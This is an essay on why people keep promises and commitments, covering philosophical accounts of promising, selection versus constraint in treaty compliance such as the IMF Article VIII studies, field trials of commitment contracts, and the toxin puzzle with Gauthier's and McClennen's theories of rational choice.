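Some philosophers derive the duty to keep a promise from a duty to follow the rules of a social practice. In *Promising*, T. M. Scanlon (1998) sides with those who see breaking a promise as a direct wrong to the person whose expectations are disappointed. On his theory, roughly, if a borrower deliberately leads a lender to expect repayment, knowing that the lender wants to be sure of it, and the lender understands what she is doing, then she must repay unless he releases her or she has some special justification.

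On Scanlon's theory, a borrower's promise matters because it invites the lender to expect repayment. She doesn't need an established form of words, since she could give the same assurance with gestures to someone who didn't speak her language. But this makes it hard to say what she owes a lender who doesn't believe her. The theory can also look circular. The lender may expect repayment only because he thinks her promise obliges her, while on the theory it obliges her only because he expects repayment. One way out is to say that the social practice of promising creates the first expectation. People generally repay when they have said "I promise", so the lender can expect her to repay, and she then has a duty not to disappoint him.

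Scanlon's theory is also about what people owe each other, but it's easy to read a motive into it, because many people dislike letting others down. A test based on the theory could separate this motive from the taste for keeping one's word. Suppose the borrower learns that the lender has written off the loan and no longer expects repayment. She should then feel freer to keep the money if she was worried about disappointing him, but not if she just wants to keep her word.

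### From obligation to motive

An argument that the borrower ought to repay changes what she does only if she believes it and cares about it. She could accept everything Rawls, Raz and Scanlon wrote and still keep the money, so none of them shows that *h* is large. But the belief that she ought to repay can lead her to do so even if it is false or she has never thought about its basis. It therefore doesn't much matter to the lender whether Raz or Murphy is right, as long as she thinks she owes him the money.

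The philosopher David Velleman has tried to derive a motive for honesty from the need to understand oneself. Suppose two people would both gain by cooperating, and one says she will cooperate while planning to cheat. If she imagines the other seeing through her plan, it looks pointless and she should drop it. But if she imagines him noticing that she has dropped it, it looks worth trying again, and so on without end. Velleman concludes that she cannot form a stable idea of what she is doing, whereas an honest person can. He thinks this gives people a reason to mean what they say, though other reasons can outweigh it.

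Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, replies that the cheat is viewing herself from the wrong person's perspective. Her plan would make perfect sense to an accomplice, even one she only imagines explaining it to. This seems right, since con artists don't appear to be confused about what they are doing. The cheat understands herself well enough, and if she lacks anything, it is concern for the person she is deceiving.

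### Deciding to do something foolish

If promising creates a new reason, people can apparently create reasons just by announcing them. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and they usually object to it in the case of decisions. If a man decides to spend his savings on lottery tickets, his decision doesn't make the plan any better. Otherwise, he could make any foolish plan reasonable by adopting it. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, makes the objection about a case in which a billionaire pays a man just for intending to drink a painful toxin. The money is a good reason to form the intention, but Levy denies that it makes drinking the toxin rational.

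Raz disagreed with part of the objection. He thought that decisions, like promises, can be reasons, because nobody could write a symphony without treating some questions as settled. But a decision can be a reason to stop reconsidering without being a reason to go ahead whatever happens. Someone who has chosen between two good flats does well to stop looking, but the man with the lottery tickets has made an obvious mistake and loses nothing by thinking again.

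The objection has less force against promises to other people, because such a promise changes something outside the promisor's mind. The lender now has a claim, and he may have handed over his money. Levy himself agrees that people are presumptively obliged to keep promises to others. He counts having promised as a "backward-looking" reason, meaning one based on what has already happened rather than on what the act will bring about.

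Foolish promises are still a problem, as when the man promises his brother that he will buy the tickets. They are hardest for Raz's theory, because if the promise excludes the man's own losses from consideration, it excludes what makes the plan foolish. Raz's best answer is that the exclusion is limited and does not cover ruin. Rawls and Scanlon can make similar exceptions for severe consequences and special justifications. In practice, the brother will often solve the problem by releasing the man from his promise.

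The view faces a different difficulty as an account of motives. People do go through with foolish plans because they said they would, and Ellingsen and Johannesson's model doesn't require them to be right to do so. If breaking her word would make the borrower miserable, she has an ordinary reason to keep it, just as she would if breaking it meant losing a bet. But guilt, unlike a lost bet, depends partly on what she believes. If someone convinces her that she owes the lender nothing, she will probably feel less guilty about keeping the money. So an argument about whether promises create reasons could affect how large *h* is.

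### Promises to oneself

In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a sovereign is not subject to its own laws. It can repeal any law that gets in its way, so it was free even before repealing it. He applies the same reasoning to people. Whoever can bind can also release, so somebody bound only to herself isn't bound. A woman who promises herself in January to save 300 can release herself from the promise in December, and she will want to when she wants to spend the money.

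One reply is that having the power to release yourself from a promise is different from using it. A lender could cancel a debt tomorrow, but until he does, the borrower owes it. Similarly, the woman who spends the 300 without thinking about her promise has broken it rather than released herself from it. That seems enough to show that a promise to oneself is possible. Whether it affects what she does depends on how hard she finds it to release herself. If she would have to admit to herself that she was giving up, she might prefer to save. But she is likely to be lenient with herself, since she is the one who wants the money.

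Levy thinks that it "borders on the nonsensical" to have a moral duty to one's past self, especially when that self has already got what it wanted. This counts against the view that a woman who made herself a promise in January can't release herself in December because only her January self could do so. Hinchman argues that someone who commits herself is aiming at agreement with a later self, who will look back on both the decision and what she did about it. His subject is what it takes to commit oneself at all, but his argument also suggests a limit on release. The woman can let herself off in December, but the following January she may look back and see that she was making excuses.

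A more practical reply is that breaking promises to yourself makes the next one harder to believe. For the woman who wants to save, losing trust in herself works much like losing other people's trust, except that it counts towards *h* because nobody else imposes it. It also fails to deter her in the same cases, such as when the temptation is very large or she will never again need to rely on a resolution.

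Levy thinks that whether a promise to oneself binds morally depends on its purpose. A promise to become a better person might bind morally, but a promise to get richer would not. On this view, most of the reason to keep the promise comes from its purpose, since a person has reason to become better whether or not she has promised to. Levy also reports that he breaks promises to himself more easily than promises to others, and that the guilt feels different. That is one philosopher's observation of himself, but many people would probably say the same. If they are right, *h* is usually smaller when there is no one else to let down.

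### When someone else holds the power of release

If the woman promises a friend that she will save, she can't release herself from the promise. She has to ask the friend, who doesn't share her temptation. Promising a friend who always agrees to release her is not much better than promising herself. If she wants to save, she should choose someone who cares whether she does and won't release her easily.

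Someone who can release a promisor from a promise can also bargain over the release. Suppose a builder has promised to finish a house by June and is then offered other work that would earn him an extra 300. If the delay would cost his client 200, he can offer her 250 to release him, and both come out ahead. If it would cost her 400, no price suits them both, and he finishes the house on time. If he had promised nothing, he might have taken the other work in either case. The promise changes what he does when the delay would cost the client more than he gains, and otherwise it changes who benefits. This assumes that he thinks he has to ask her, or that a court would make him pay if he didn't.

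According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Owens argues that people often want the authority a promise gives them for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, I get the right to decide whether you drive me, and I may value that right apart from any interest in knowing what you will do. You would then wrong me by not turning up, even if I had already found another lift and would gladly have released you. The entry also covers the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who thinks people need the power to promise in order to have close relationships on equal terms. Both explain why it matters to ask for release even when the answer is sure to be yes.

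An organisation that publishes a policy and keeps the right to amend it is closer to Hobbes's sovereign than to the builder. Other people may rely on the policy, but none of them can insist on it. The son in Rawls's example, by contrast, can't get out of his promise by asking, because the only person who could have released him is dead. But nobody is left to complain if he breaks it, and whether the servant gets a share depends on *e* and *h* alone.

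## The view that commitments mostly reveal what their makers would do anyway

Outside costs and inner costs can both give someone a reason to keep a promise. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that promises change much, because the same costs also affect who is willing to promise. Suppose a lender will lend 300 to anyone, but invites borrowers to sign a promise to repay, with a penalty of 250 for breaking it. A borrower whose existing incentive to repay is 400 loses nothing by signing, since she will repay and never owe the penalty. A borrower with no incentive to repay will avoid signing, because keeping the money leaves her 300 better off if she hasn't signed and only 50 better off if she has. So nearly everyone who signs repays, but nearly all of them would have repaid anyway.

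On this view, a commitment mostly separates people who already mean to do something from people who don't. A heavier penalty may then raise the compliance rate just because more of the people who might not follow through decline to commit.

### Splitting the gap

Suppose that 90 per cent of the states that sign a treaty do what it requires, compared with 50 per cent of the states that don't sign. If 80 per cent of the signers would have complied anyway, the treaty raised their compliance by only 10 points. The other 30 points of the 40-point gap are due to selection, meaning that the two groups already differed before anyone signed.

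In general, let *s* be the share of signers who comply, *n* the share of non-signers who do, and *u* the share of signers who would have complied if they had not signed. Then

*s* − *n* = (*s* − *u*) + (*u* − *n*)

The first bracket is the treaty's effect on those who signed, and the second is selection. Researchers can count *s* and *n* but cannot observe *u*, so most disputes about whether a commitment works are about how to estimate *u*. The treaty would account for the whole gap if *u* were 50 and for none of it if *u* were 90.

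Assuming that signing put nobody off complying, out of 100 signers in this example, 80 comply and would have done so anyway, 10 comply because they signed, and 10 break the treaty. The chance that any given signer who complied did so because they signed is therefore only one in nine.

The effect on signers may also be a poor guide to what would happen if the other states joined. Half of the non-signers don't comply, so they have more room to improve. But they may have stayed out because complying would be too burdensome, in which case signing might not change what they do.

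Selection can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. As von Stein points out in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), doctors could not test a drug by letting people decide whether to take it, because the sick would take it and the healthy would not. Those who took it might look worse off even if it worked. Similarly, people may join a strict savings scheme because they know they overspend. Suppose that 60 per cent of joiners and 60 per cent of non-joiners save enough, but only 40 per cent of the joiners would have done so without the scheme. The scheme raises the joiners' rate by 20 points, but a comparison of the two groups shows no difference, because without it the joiners would have been 20 points behind.

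The sceptic needs to show that the people who commit are the ones most likely to comply anyway. That seems more plausible for commitments meant to reassure others than for commitments people make to control themselves.

### Commitments as signals

Hume said that if promises expressed only a resolution, they would declare the motives people already had. That could still be useful, since other people often want to know those motives. Suppose a lender has two applicants and can't tell them apart. One would repay every loan, and a long series of loans would be worth 500 to her. The other would default on the first loan and gain 300. If the lender asks each of them to spend 400 on an audit of her accounts before he lends, only the first will agree. Signing the loan agreement may have no effect on whether she repays, but paying for the audit shows the lender that she will, so he lends money he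 would otherwise have kept.

If the audit costs only 50, both applicants will pay for it and the lender learns nothing. A bare statement of good intentions is even easier to make, so it is no more informative. The same is true of a pledge that requires only what everyone already does, such as a safety pledge that every AI developer could sign without changing anything. Observers can learn much from a commitment only if making it would leave those who don't mean to keep it worse off.

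A penalty for default can also be a signal. The first applicant can offer to forfeit 1,000 if she defaults, because she expects to repay. The second would have to repay or not take the loan. Political scientists call paying a cost in advance "sinking costs" and accepting a later penalty "tying hands". The audit only reveals something about the borrower, whereas the penalty also gives her a new reason to repay.

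That difference matters when circumstances change. If the first applicant loses her business in June, the money she spent on an audit in January gives her no reason to repay in December, while a forfeit still would. A lender who relies on a signal therefore has to keep checking whether the borrower still has reasons to repay.

### Treaties that ask for little

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally comply with the regulatory treaties they sign, although they seldom punish each other for violations. The scholars attributed most violations to vague terms, states' limited capacity, and social and economic changes that governments can't control. They concluded that better ways of settling disputes, technical help and more openness would do more good than enforcement.

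*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepted that compliance was high but disputed that this showed enforcement was unnecessary. States choose what goes into their treaties, and they rarely spend much time negotiating terms they expect to break. They may comply without enforcement because the treaties require little of them.

They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets has done any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds that the orchestras in both make similarly few mistakes. Since hers now rehearse 75 per cent less, she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, and without knowing how hard the music was, she can't learn much from counting mistakes.

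Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States can choose terms that require little departure, and this selection of terms can occur even if every state signs. There would then be no non-signers to compare the signers with, and compliance could be perfect while the treaty changed almost nothing.

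They use a model of two countries to show why deep treaties need enforcement. Without an agreement, each country sets a tariff of 100 per cent. Both would gain from cutting tariffs together, but each would gain more if it kept its own tariff while the other cut. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so a longer punishment is needed to deter cheating. In their numerical example, each period counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even if any cheating ended cooperation for ever, the countries could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

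Many of the treaties they examine look shallow. In the 1970s, the first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The second let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 per cent by 1985. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. World trade rules, however, became more demanding, and enforcement grew with them. Under the old system, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members had authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, set up in 1995, made authorisation automatic unless every member objects.

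States sometimes cheated on ambitious treaties that had little enforcement. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and the United States, Japan and Italy all exceeded its limits or built ships larger than they had announced. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced.

The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with the argument. One of them cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that this cut may be less of a departure than it seems, because the Soviet system that had built up the weapons was disappearing. They are probably right that Soviet policy in 1980 was a poor guide to what Russia would have done in the 1990s. But the argument then depends heavily on an estimate of what states would have done without a treaty, which nobody can check.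 A critic who is free to choose that estimate can make almost any treaty look shallow. The timing of cuts doesn't settle the matter either, since producers may have made some of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals because they knew a treaty was coming.

### The dispute over Article VIII

Political scientists have tried to measure selection most carefully for Article VIII of the agreement that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts Article VIII undertakes not to restrict payments for current international transactions. It must, for example, make foreign currency available to importers who have foreign bills to pay. Governments often want to break this rule when reserves are low. Acceptance is voluntary and irreversible. The IMF does not directly reward governments that accept, and it usually does not punish those that later break the rule.

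In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) used yearly records from 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. By von Stein's later count, governments that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF agreement restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26 per cent), while those that had not did so in 1,326 of 1,746 (76 per cent). Accepting the article may not explain all of this 50-point gap, because a country with a strong economy finds it easier both to sign and to comply.

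To allow for this, Simmons used a logit model, which estimates how several factors together affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model accounted for economic growth, the balance of payments, reserves, swings in export and import prices, borrowing from the IMF and the time since a government last imposed restrictions. Of two countries alike in these respects, the one that had not signed had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments and the one that had signed had a 69 per cent chance, an effect of 18 points. The effect was largest two years after a country's last restriction, at about 27 points, and had almost disappeared after six years.

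Her explanation is a version of Hume's. Investors and traders prefer governments that keep their word, and a government that signs a treaty stakes more of its reputation than one that merely announces a policy. In the terms used here, signing adds an outside cost *a*, which the market imposes. She also found that signatories were much more likely to break the rule when neighbouring countries were breaking it. This supports her explanation, because a breach reveals less about a government when many others are breaking the rule too.

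Von Stein objected that the model could only account for factors that had been measured. A government that has become committed to open markets will probably sign the article and also avoid restrictions, but no statistic records its commitment. Researchers using the model would therefore attribute the result to the treaty. She also found signs that the change came before the signature. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the four years before signing. Once she allowed for economic conditions, countries in those four years behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. The IMF's practice would produce this pattern, because it usually pressed governments to lift their restrictions before encouraging them to sign.

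She then estimated three equations together. One predicted whether a country signed, another whether a signatory restricted payments, and the third whether a non-signatory did. Estimating them together allowed for a correlation between the unmeasured causes of signing and those of restricting payments. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, which means that the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. To estimate the treaty's effect, she compared the predicted behaviour of an average non-signatory with what the equation for signatories predicted for the same country. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

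Von Stein concluded that the article works mainly as a screen. Signing takes political effort, which deters governments that don't intend to comply, so markets can learn something from a signature even if it doesn't bind anyone. She thinks a signature will do little to restrain a government if the conditions that led it to sign change.

In a reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, just as the borrower's forfeit both identifies honest borrowers and deters default. If breaking a treaty has serious consequences, governments that expect to break it will stay out, so finding selection is not evidence that those consequences are absent. They add that a government may lift its restrictions early because it wants to sign and keep a good reputation afterwards, in which case the improvement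 before signing is partly an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, since restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing. Countries that eventually signed also restricted payments less than those that never did, even long before they signed.

Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in her model. It included a variable marking the years after a country signed, which perfectly predicts that the country is a signatory, so the model has no valid estimates, even if a computer program prints some. They also argued that most of the difference between the two studies came from other choices, such as how each handled the time since the last restriction, rather than from the correction for unmeasured selection. When they kept those choices and removed only the correction, the estimated effect in the first year rose from about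 10 points to about 14.

Their own method was matching. They followed 66 signers over six years each, with the signing in the fifth. They searched 1,634 other six-year periods for countries that had not signed but had the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They also compared how open each country was to foreign capital, whether it belonged to the world trade system and how democratic it was, as rough measures of political will. Between 42 and 47 of the signers had a good match. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year it happened and by 24.2 points in the year after. Both figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval just includes zero for the first and runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points for the second.

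Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching has its own weakness, since it assumes that countries alike on everything measured are also alike in whatever else affects the result. That is doubtful here because of how countries join. In the one set of matches they describe in detail, about 66 per cent of the future signers still had restrictions in the year before they signed. Since the IMF generally did not let a country sign while it kept restrictions, most of those governments must have decided to lift them at about the time they signed. A government might have made that decision for its own reasons and signed because it was now able to. A comparison based on the previous four years would count the lifting of restrictions as an effect of the treaty. The method may also have left out, for lack of a match, many of the countries that best fit the sceptic's account. Restrictions had fallen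 by more than half before signing among signers as a whole, but had hardly fallen among the matched countries.

*Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018), a later reanalysis, allowed for unmeasured causes while making weaker assumptions about how they are distributed. Its results partly support both sides, because the treaty article both screens states and constrains them. The constraint is weaker than Simmons first estimated but lasts longer.

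None of these studies attributes close to the full 50-point gap to the treaty. The largest estimate is 27 points, for countries two years past their last restriction, and the smallest are near zero. These estimates are consistent with signers already being much more likely to comply, and with the treaty having some added effect while a government's new policy is still fragile. More precise estimates would need governments to sign at random, which they will never do.

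### Offering contracts at random

Researchers can come closer to this with individuals. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, review arrangements people make to help themselves carry out their plans. They call an arrangement hard if failure has large economic consequences, as with a savings account that pays no interest after a missed deposit, and soft if the cost is mainly psychological, as with an ordinary account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". Soft commitments depend on the inner cost *h*, while hard ones add an outside cost or remove an option. Soft commitments seem to be more common, though economists have studied them less. Of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007, 52 per cent were confident of success and 12 per cent succeeded. This doesn't show whether resolutions work, because nobody knows how many of the same people would have succeeded without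 one.

Comparing people who choose a contract with people who don't would have the same selection problem as a laboratory game where players choose whether to promise. Researchers can avoid this by choosing at random who gets the offer and comparing everyone who got it with everyone who didn't. People who decline have to stay in the offered group, because without them the group would be unusual in whatever way led its members to accept.

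The earlier treaty figures show how this works. Suppose that half of the people who get an offer accept it, and that 90 per cent of those who accept and 50 per cent of those who refuse reach their goal. The overall success rate is 70 per cent. A group without the offer contains the same mixture of people, but the half who would have accepted succeed only 80 per cent of the time, so its overall rate is 65 per cent. Researchers observe the two overall rates, which differ by 5 points. If the offer did nothing for those who refused it, the whole difference comes from the half who accepted, and the effect on them is 5 divided by 0.5, or 10 points. Since 90 per cent of them succeeded, 80 per cent would have done so anyway, which gives researchers an estimate of the otherwise unobservable *u*.

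The economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin used this design in a trial with a Philippine bank, published in 2006. The bank offered 710 people, picked at random from 1,777 current and former clients, an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of the 710, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among the people offered the account than among the comparison group, even though most of those offered it had turned it down.

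Karlan, Xavier Giné and Jonathan Zinman reported a similar trial with Philippine smokers in 2010. Smokers who signed the contract put their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent of those offered the contract signed it, but the pass rate was 3 percentage points higher among smokers who were offered it than among those who were not. If the offer did not affect those who refused, the contract raised the pass rate among those who signed by about 27 points. The difference persisted in a surprise test after a year, when nobody had any money at stake.

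These results are hard to explain by selection alone. If only smokers about to quit anyway had signed, just as many people would have quit without the offer. But the sceptic is right that few people sign contracts like this, and the trial doesn't show what the contract would have done for the 89 per cent who refused.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 that they would receive only if they visited the gym a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more, so the only good reason to pick it was to push oneself to go. Sixty-four per cent picked it when the minimum was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12, and 32 per cent when it was 16. To measure the effect of the 12-visit condition, the researchers assigned it to some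 members at random, and those members went 3.51 more times on average.

### Contracts that work against their signers

A contract can change what people do and still leave them worse off. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner called Rachel who, before a ten-mile training run, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. She may underestimate how much she will want to stop, and so walk anyway and lose the money. Or the contract may make her keep running when she would have been right to stop. Halfway round, she knows more about how much running hurts than she did when she signed, when she may have forgotten how bad it was last time. Economists nevertheless often assume that the earlier self knows best.

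In the gym study, Carrera and colleagues found signs of the first problem. They estimated that members valued a delayed benefit at 55 per cent of its full worth, but expected to value it at 84 per cent in the future. Someone who makes this mistake will think $80 is enough to get her to the gym when it isn't. They estimated that people who chose the 12-visit contract lost the equivalent of about $19 each, judged by their own long-run interests. A small payment for each visit, offered to everyone, would have raised attendance by as much and done more good.

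The researchers also offered members contracts that paid $80 if they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Few members would want to commit to going less, but between 27 and 34 per cent chose each of these contracts. People who chose a contract to go more were also more likely to choose one to go less. The researchers checked whether members had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention, and neither explained the result. They think many people misjudge what an unfamiliar contract is worth to them, or tend to accept whatever new option they are offered.

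If people chose contracts mainly because they knew they had trouble with self-control, making them more aware of it should have increased demand. Some members received a report of their past visits and a warning that people at their gym usually overestimated how often they would go. Those members valued incentives that would change their behaviour more highly, but they were less likely to choose contracts to go more. Perhaps they had realised how likely they were to miss the target and lose the $80.

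Random errors of this kind weaken a commitment as a signal. About half of the people who signed contracts to visit more had also signed contracts to visit less, so signing up for at least 12 visits may not show that a member is unusually determined.

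## Whether it is rational to keep a commitment once its benefit is in hand

Some commitments bring their benefit before they have to be carried out. A borrower who has promised to repay already has the lender's money, and breaking her word won't take it away. If nobody will penalize her and she will feel no guilt, she seems only to lose by repaying. Some philosophers think a rational person would repay anyway, because repaying belongs to a plan that has left her better off. If they are right, *h* can be large even for someone who wouldn't suffer at all from breaking her word, because her reasoning about plans would lead her to keep it.

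### The toxin puzzle

The usual test case comes from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983). A billionaire shows a woman a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in her account hours before she would drink it.

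Kavka puts no price on the illness, but suppose she would pay 1,000 to avoid it. Things could then turn out in four ways:

| | She drinks | She doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| She intends to drink | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| She doesn't intend to drink | −1,000 | 0 |

She would do best to intend to drink and then not drink, but she can't plan to do that. If she plans at midnight to change her mind in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will show that. She also can't plan to drink without intending to. That leaves two plans: intending to drink and drinking, which is worth 999,000, or doing neither, which is worth nothing.

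She would prefer the 999,000, but Kavka thinks she will find that plan impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to adopt. She knows at midnight that by the afternoon, drinking will leave her 1,000 worse off and gain her nothing. In his view, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. People can't intend something just because intending it would benefit them, any more than they can believe something for that reason.

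In Kavka's story, a relative suggests that she give herself a reason to drink by promising someone who would never release her, or by signing a contract that hands everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink. Either would work, but the billionaire's terms forbid such arrangements, along with tricks like hypnosis, so she can't use any of Schelling's devices. If Kavka had allowed them, she would drink to avoid a penalty, and the case would show only that penalties work. He also assumes that she isn't one of the unusual people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. So *e* and *a* are zero, abandoning her plan wouldn't hurt her, and *g* is 1,000, which means that if she drinks, only the commitment itself can explain it.

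### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a similar case in which the commitment is a promise. A man's car has broken down in the desert, and the only other driver around will take him home if he pays her when they arrive. He has no money with him, and he is such a poor liar that she can tell whether he intends to pay. Once he is home, she can't make him pay. Suppose the ride is worth 1,000,000 to him and she wants 1,000. He gains 999,000 if she drives him and he pays, 1,000,000 if she drives him and he doesn't, and nothing if she leaves him there.

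The hitchhiker faces the same calculation as the woman in the toxin puzzle, but many people would find it easier to accept that he should pay than that she should drink. This is probably because drinking the toxin does nobody any good, whereas the driver has earned her money and would have a complaint if he kept it. The case tests commitment alone only if we suppose that he doesn't mind wronging the driver. That is hard to keep in mind, so a feeling that he ought to pay is weak evidence about what is rational for him.

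### Sophisticated and resolute choice

A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the later choice. In the afternoon, the woman will compare losing 1,000 with losing nothing, so she won't drink. Since she knows this at midnight, she can't intend to drink, and she ends up with nothing. The hitchhiker will make the same comparison at his front door. The driver can see that he will, so she leaves him in the desert. Both lose a fortune because it is foreseeable that they would choose to save 1,000, even though neither is weak-willed or has miscalculated.

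The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that people can do better through resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, even if a fresh choice would favour something else. In the toxin case, a resolute woman compares 999,000 with nothing at midnight and decides to drink. The scanner detects a real intention because she isn't thinking of changing her mind, and in the afternoon she drinks because that was the plan. A resolute hitchhiker pays for the same reason, and the driver, who can see that he will, takes him home. Levy notes that McClennen treats the toxin case as a problem of coordination within one person. The woman at midnight can get the million only if the woman in the afternoon will drink.

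Being resolute also leaves a person better off than using a precommitment device. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, imagines that the woman could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. If the donor accepted this as proof of her intention, the money would be worth both the miserable night and the day's illness. If the night were as bad for her as losing another 500, she would come out 998,500 ahead, while someone who could simply make up her mind would come out 999,000 ahead.

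A resolute person need not stick to a plan whatever happens. If the woman learns in the morning that the toxin causes permanent damage, she is no longer in the situation she planned for. It is harder to explain why she should drink if everything is as she expected. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, objects that strong resolution gives too little role to a person's agency when the time comes to act, as if she could no longer choose. McClennen could reply that she is free to refuse and drinks because she still endorses the plan. That would answer the charge that she isn't choosing, but she would still need a reason to follow the plan rather than avoid an afternoon of pain.

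### Gauthier's test

Gauthier tries to supply that reason. In his version of Hume's story of the two farmers, the one whose crop ripens first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no need to be trusted in future. He doesn't care about his neighbour, and he is bad at deceiving people. She will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will help her in return. Gauthier writes about assurances rather than promises to keep the morality of promising out of the argument. If the farmer thinks he will have no good reason to return her help, he can't sincerely say that he will.

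Rational choice theorists usually judge each act by its future consequences. Gauthier instead judges ways of deliberating by how well a person's life goes if she uses them, counting both the opportunities they open up and the acts they lead to. A farmer who takes his own assurances seriously gets help with his harvest, and even after returning that help he is better off than a farmer who considers only what will be best from now on and has to harvest alone.

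On this basis, Gauthier proposes that a person should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. Let *B* be what the commitment has brought her and *c* the cost of carrying it out. The condition is then

*B* > *c*

A sophisticated chooser ignores the benefit *B*, because she has it whether or not she keeps the commitment, so she won't keep it if *c* is above zero. Gauthier's test instead compares keeping the commitment with never having made it. On this test the woman drinks and the hitchhiker pays, because each gains 1,000,000 and loses only 1,000. They can foresee that they will do so, which lets them sincerely intend it. The test also rules out foolish commitments. If the billionaire had offered only 800, drinking would leave the woman 200 worse off than turning him down. She wouldn't drink, and because she would know that in advance, she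 couldn't form the intention needed to win the 800.

### Threats that have failed

The conclusion is different for threats. Gauthier describes two neighbours who share the upkeep of a lane. Suppose the open lane is worth 1,000 a year to each of them and costs 600 to maintain. While they split the cost, each gains 700. Then one realises that the other would maintain the lane alone if she had to, and he proposes to stop paying. She threatens to let it fall into ruin if he does.

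If the threat works, they go on as before. If it fails, she can pay the whole 600 and be 400 ahead, or carry out the threat and get nothing. She would have had the 400 if she had never threatened him, so carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than never having made it, and on Gauthier's test she shouldn't carry it out. A threat has to be carried out only after it has failed, when *B* is zero, whereas an assurance has to be kept only after it has worked, when there is a *B* to weigh against the cost.

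In the 1980s Gauthier argued that it could be rational to carry out a failed threat if making it had been a good bet. He later changed his mind because someone who makes a threat expects to gain by it, and when it fails she learns that she hasn't. Someone who has to honour an assurance has usually learned no such thing, because he has already received the help he wanted.

A drawback of this result is that a rational person can't sincerely make a threat even when it would probably work. The test also rules out some useful assurances. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer's life goes as well as 5 on some scale if he and his neighbour work alone. If they help each other, he has an 80 per cent chance of 8 and a 20 per cent chance of 0, and he finds out which only after she has helped him. The average is 6.4, so the exchange is a good bet. But if he is unlucky, returning her help leaves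 him with 0 when he could have had 5, so under the test he shouldn't return it. He can therefore sincerely offer only an assurance with an exception for bad luck. His neighbour gets 9 if they work alone, 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he doesn't. With the exception, she can expect only 8, so she refuses, and they both miss a good exchange.

To solve this, Gauthier applies the test to policies as well as single commitments. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One price war may cost it more than it recovers, even counting the effect on its reputation, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Similarly, a farmer who made ten of those risky exchanges could expect a total of 64, compared with 50 from working alone, so he can keep his word in a bad year and still expect to be better off overall. But a policy can't justify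 what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring disaster on the person who carried it out. The disaster would outweigh anything the policy could have gained her, so he thinks nobody rational could sincerely make such a threat.

### Regret at the end of the plan

Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, reaches the opposite answer about the toxin and rejects both sophisticated and resolute choice. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman thinks that resolute choice leaves people too little room to act on a new view of their options, and that sophisticated choice can't explain why they should sometimes stick to a plan they would now rather drop.

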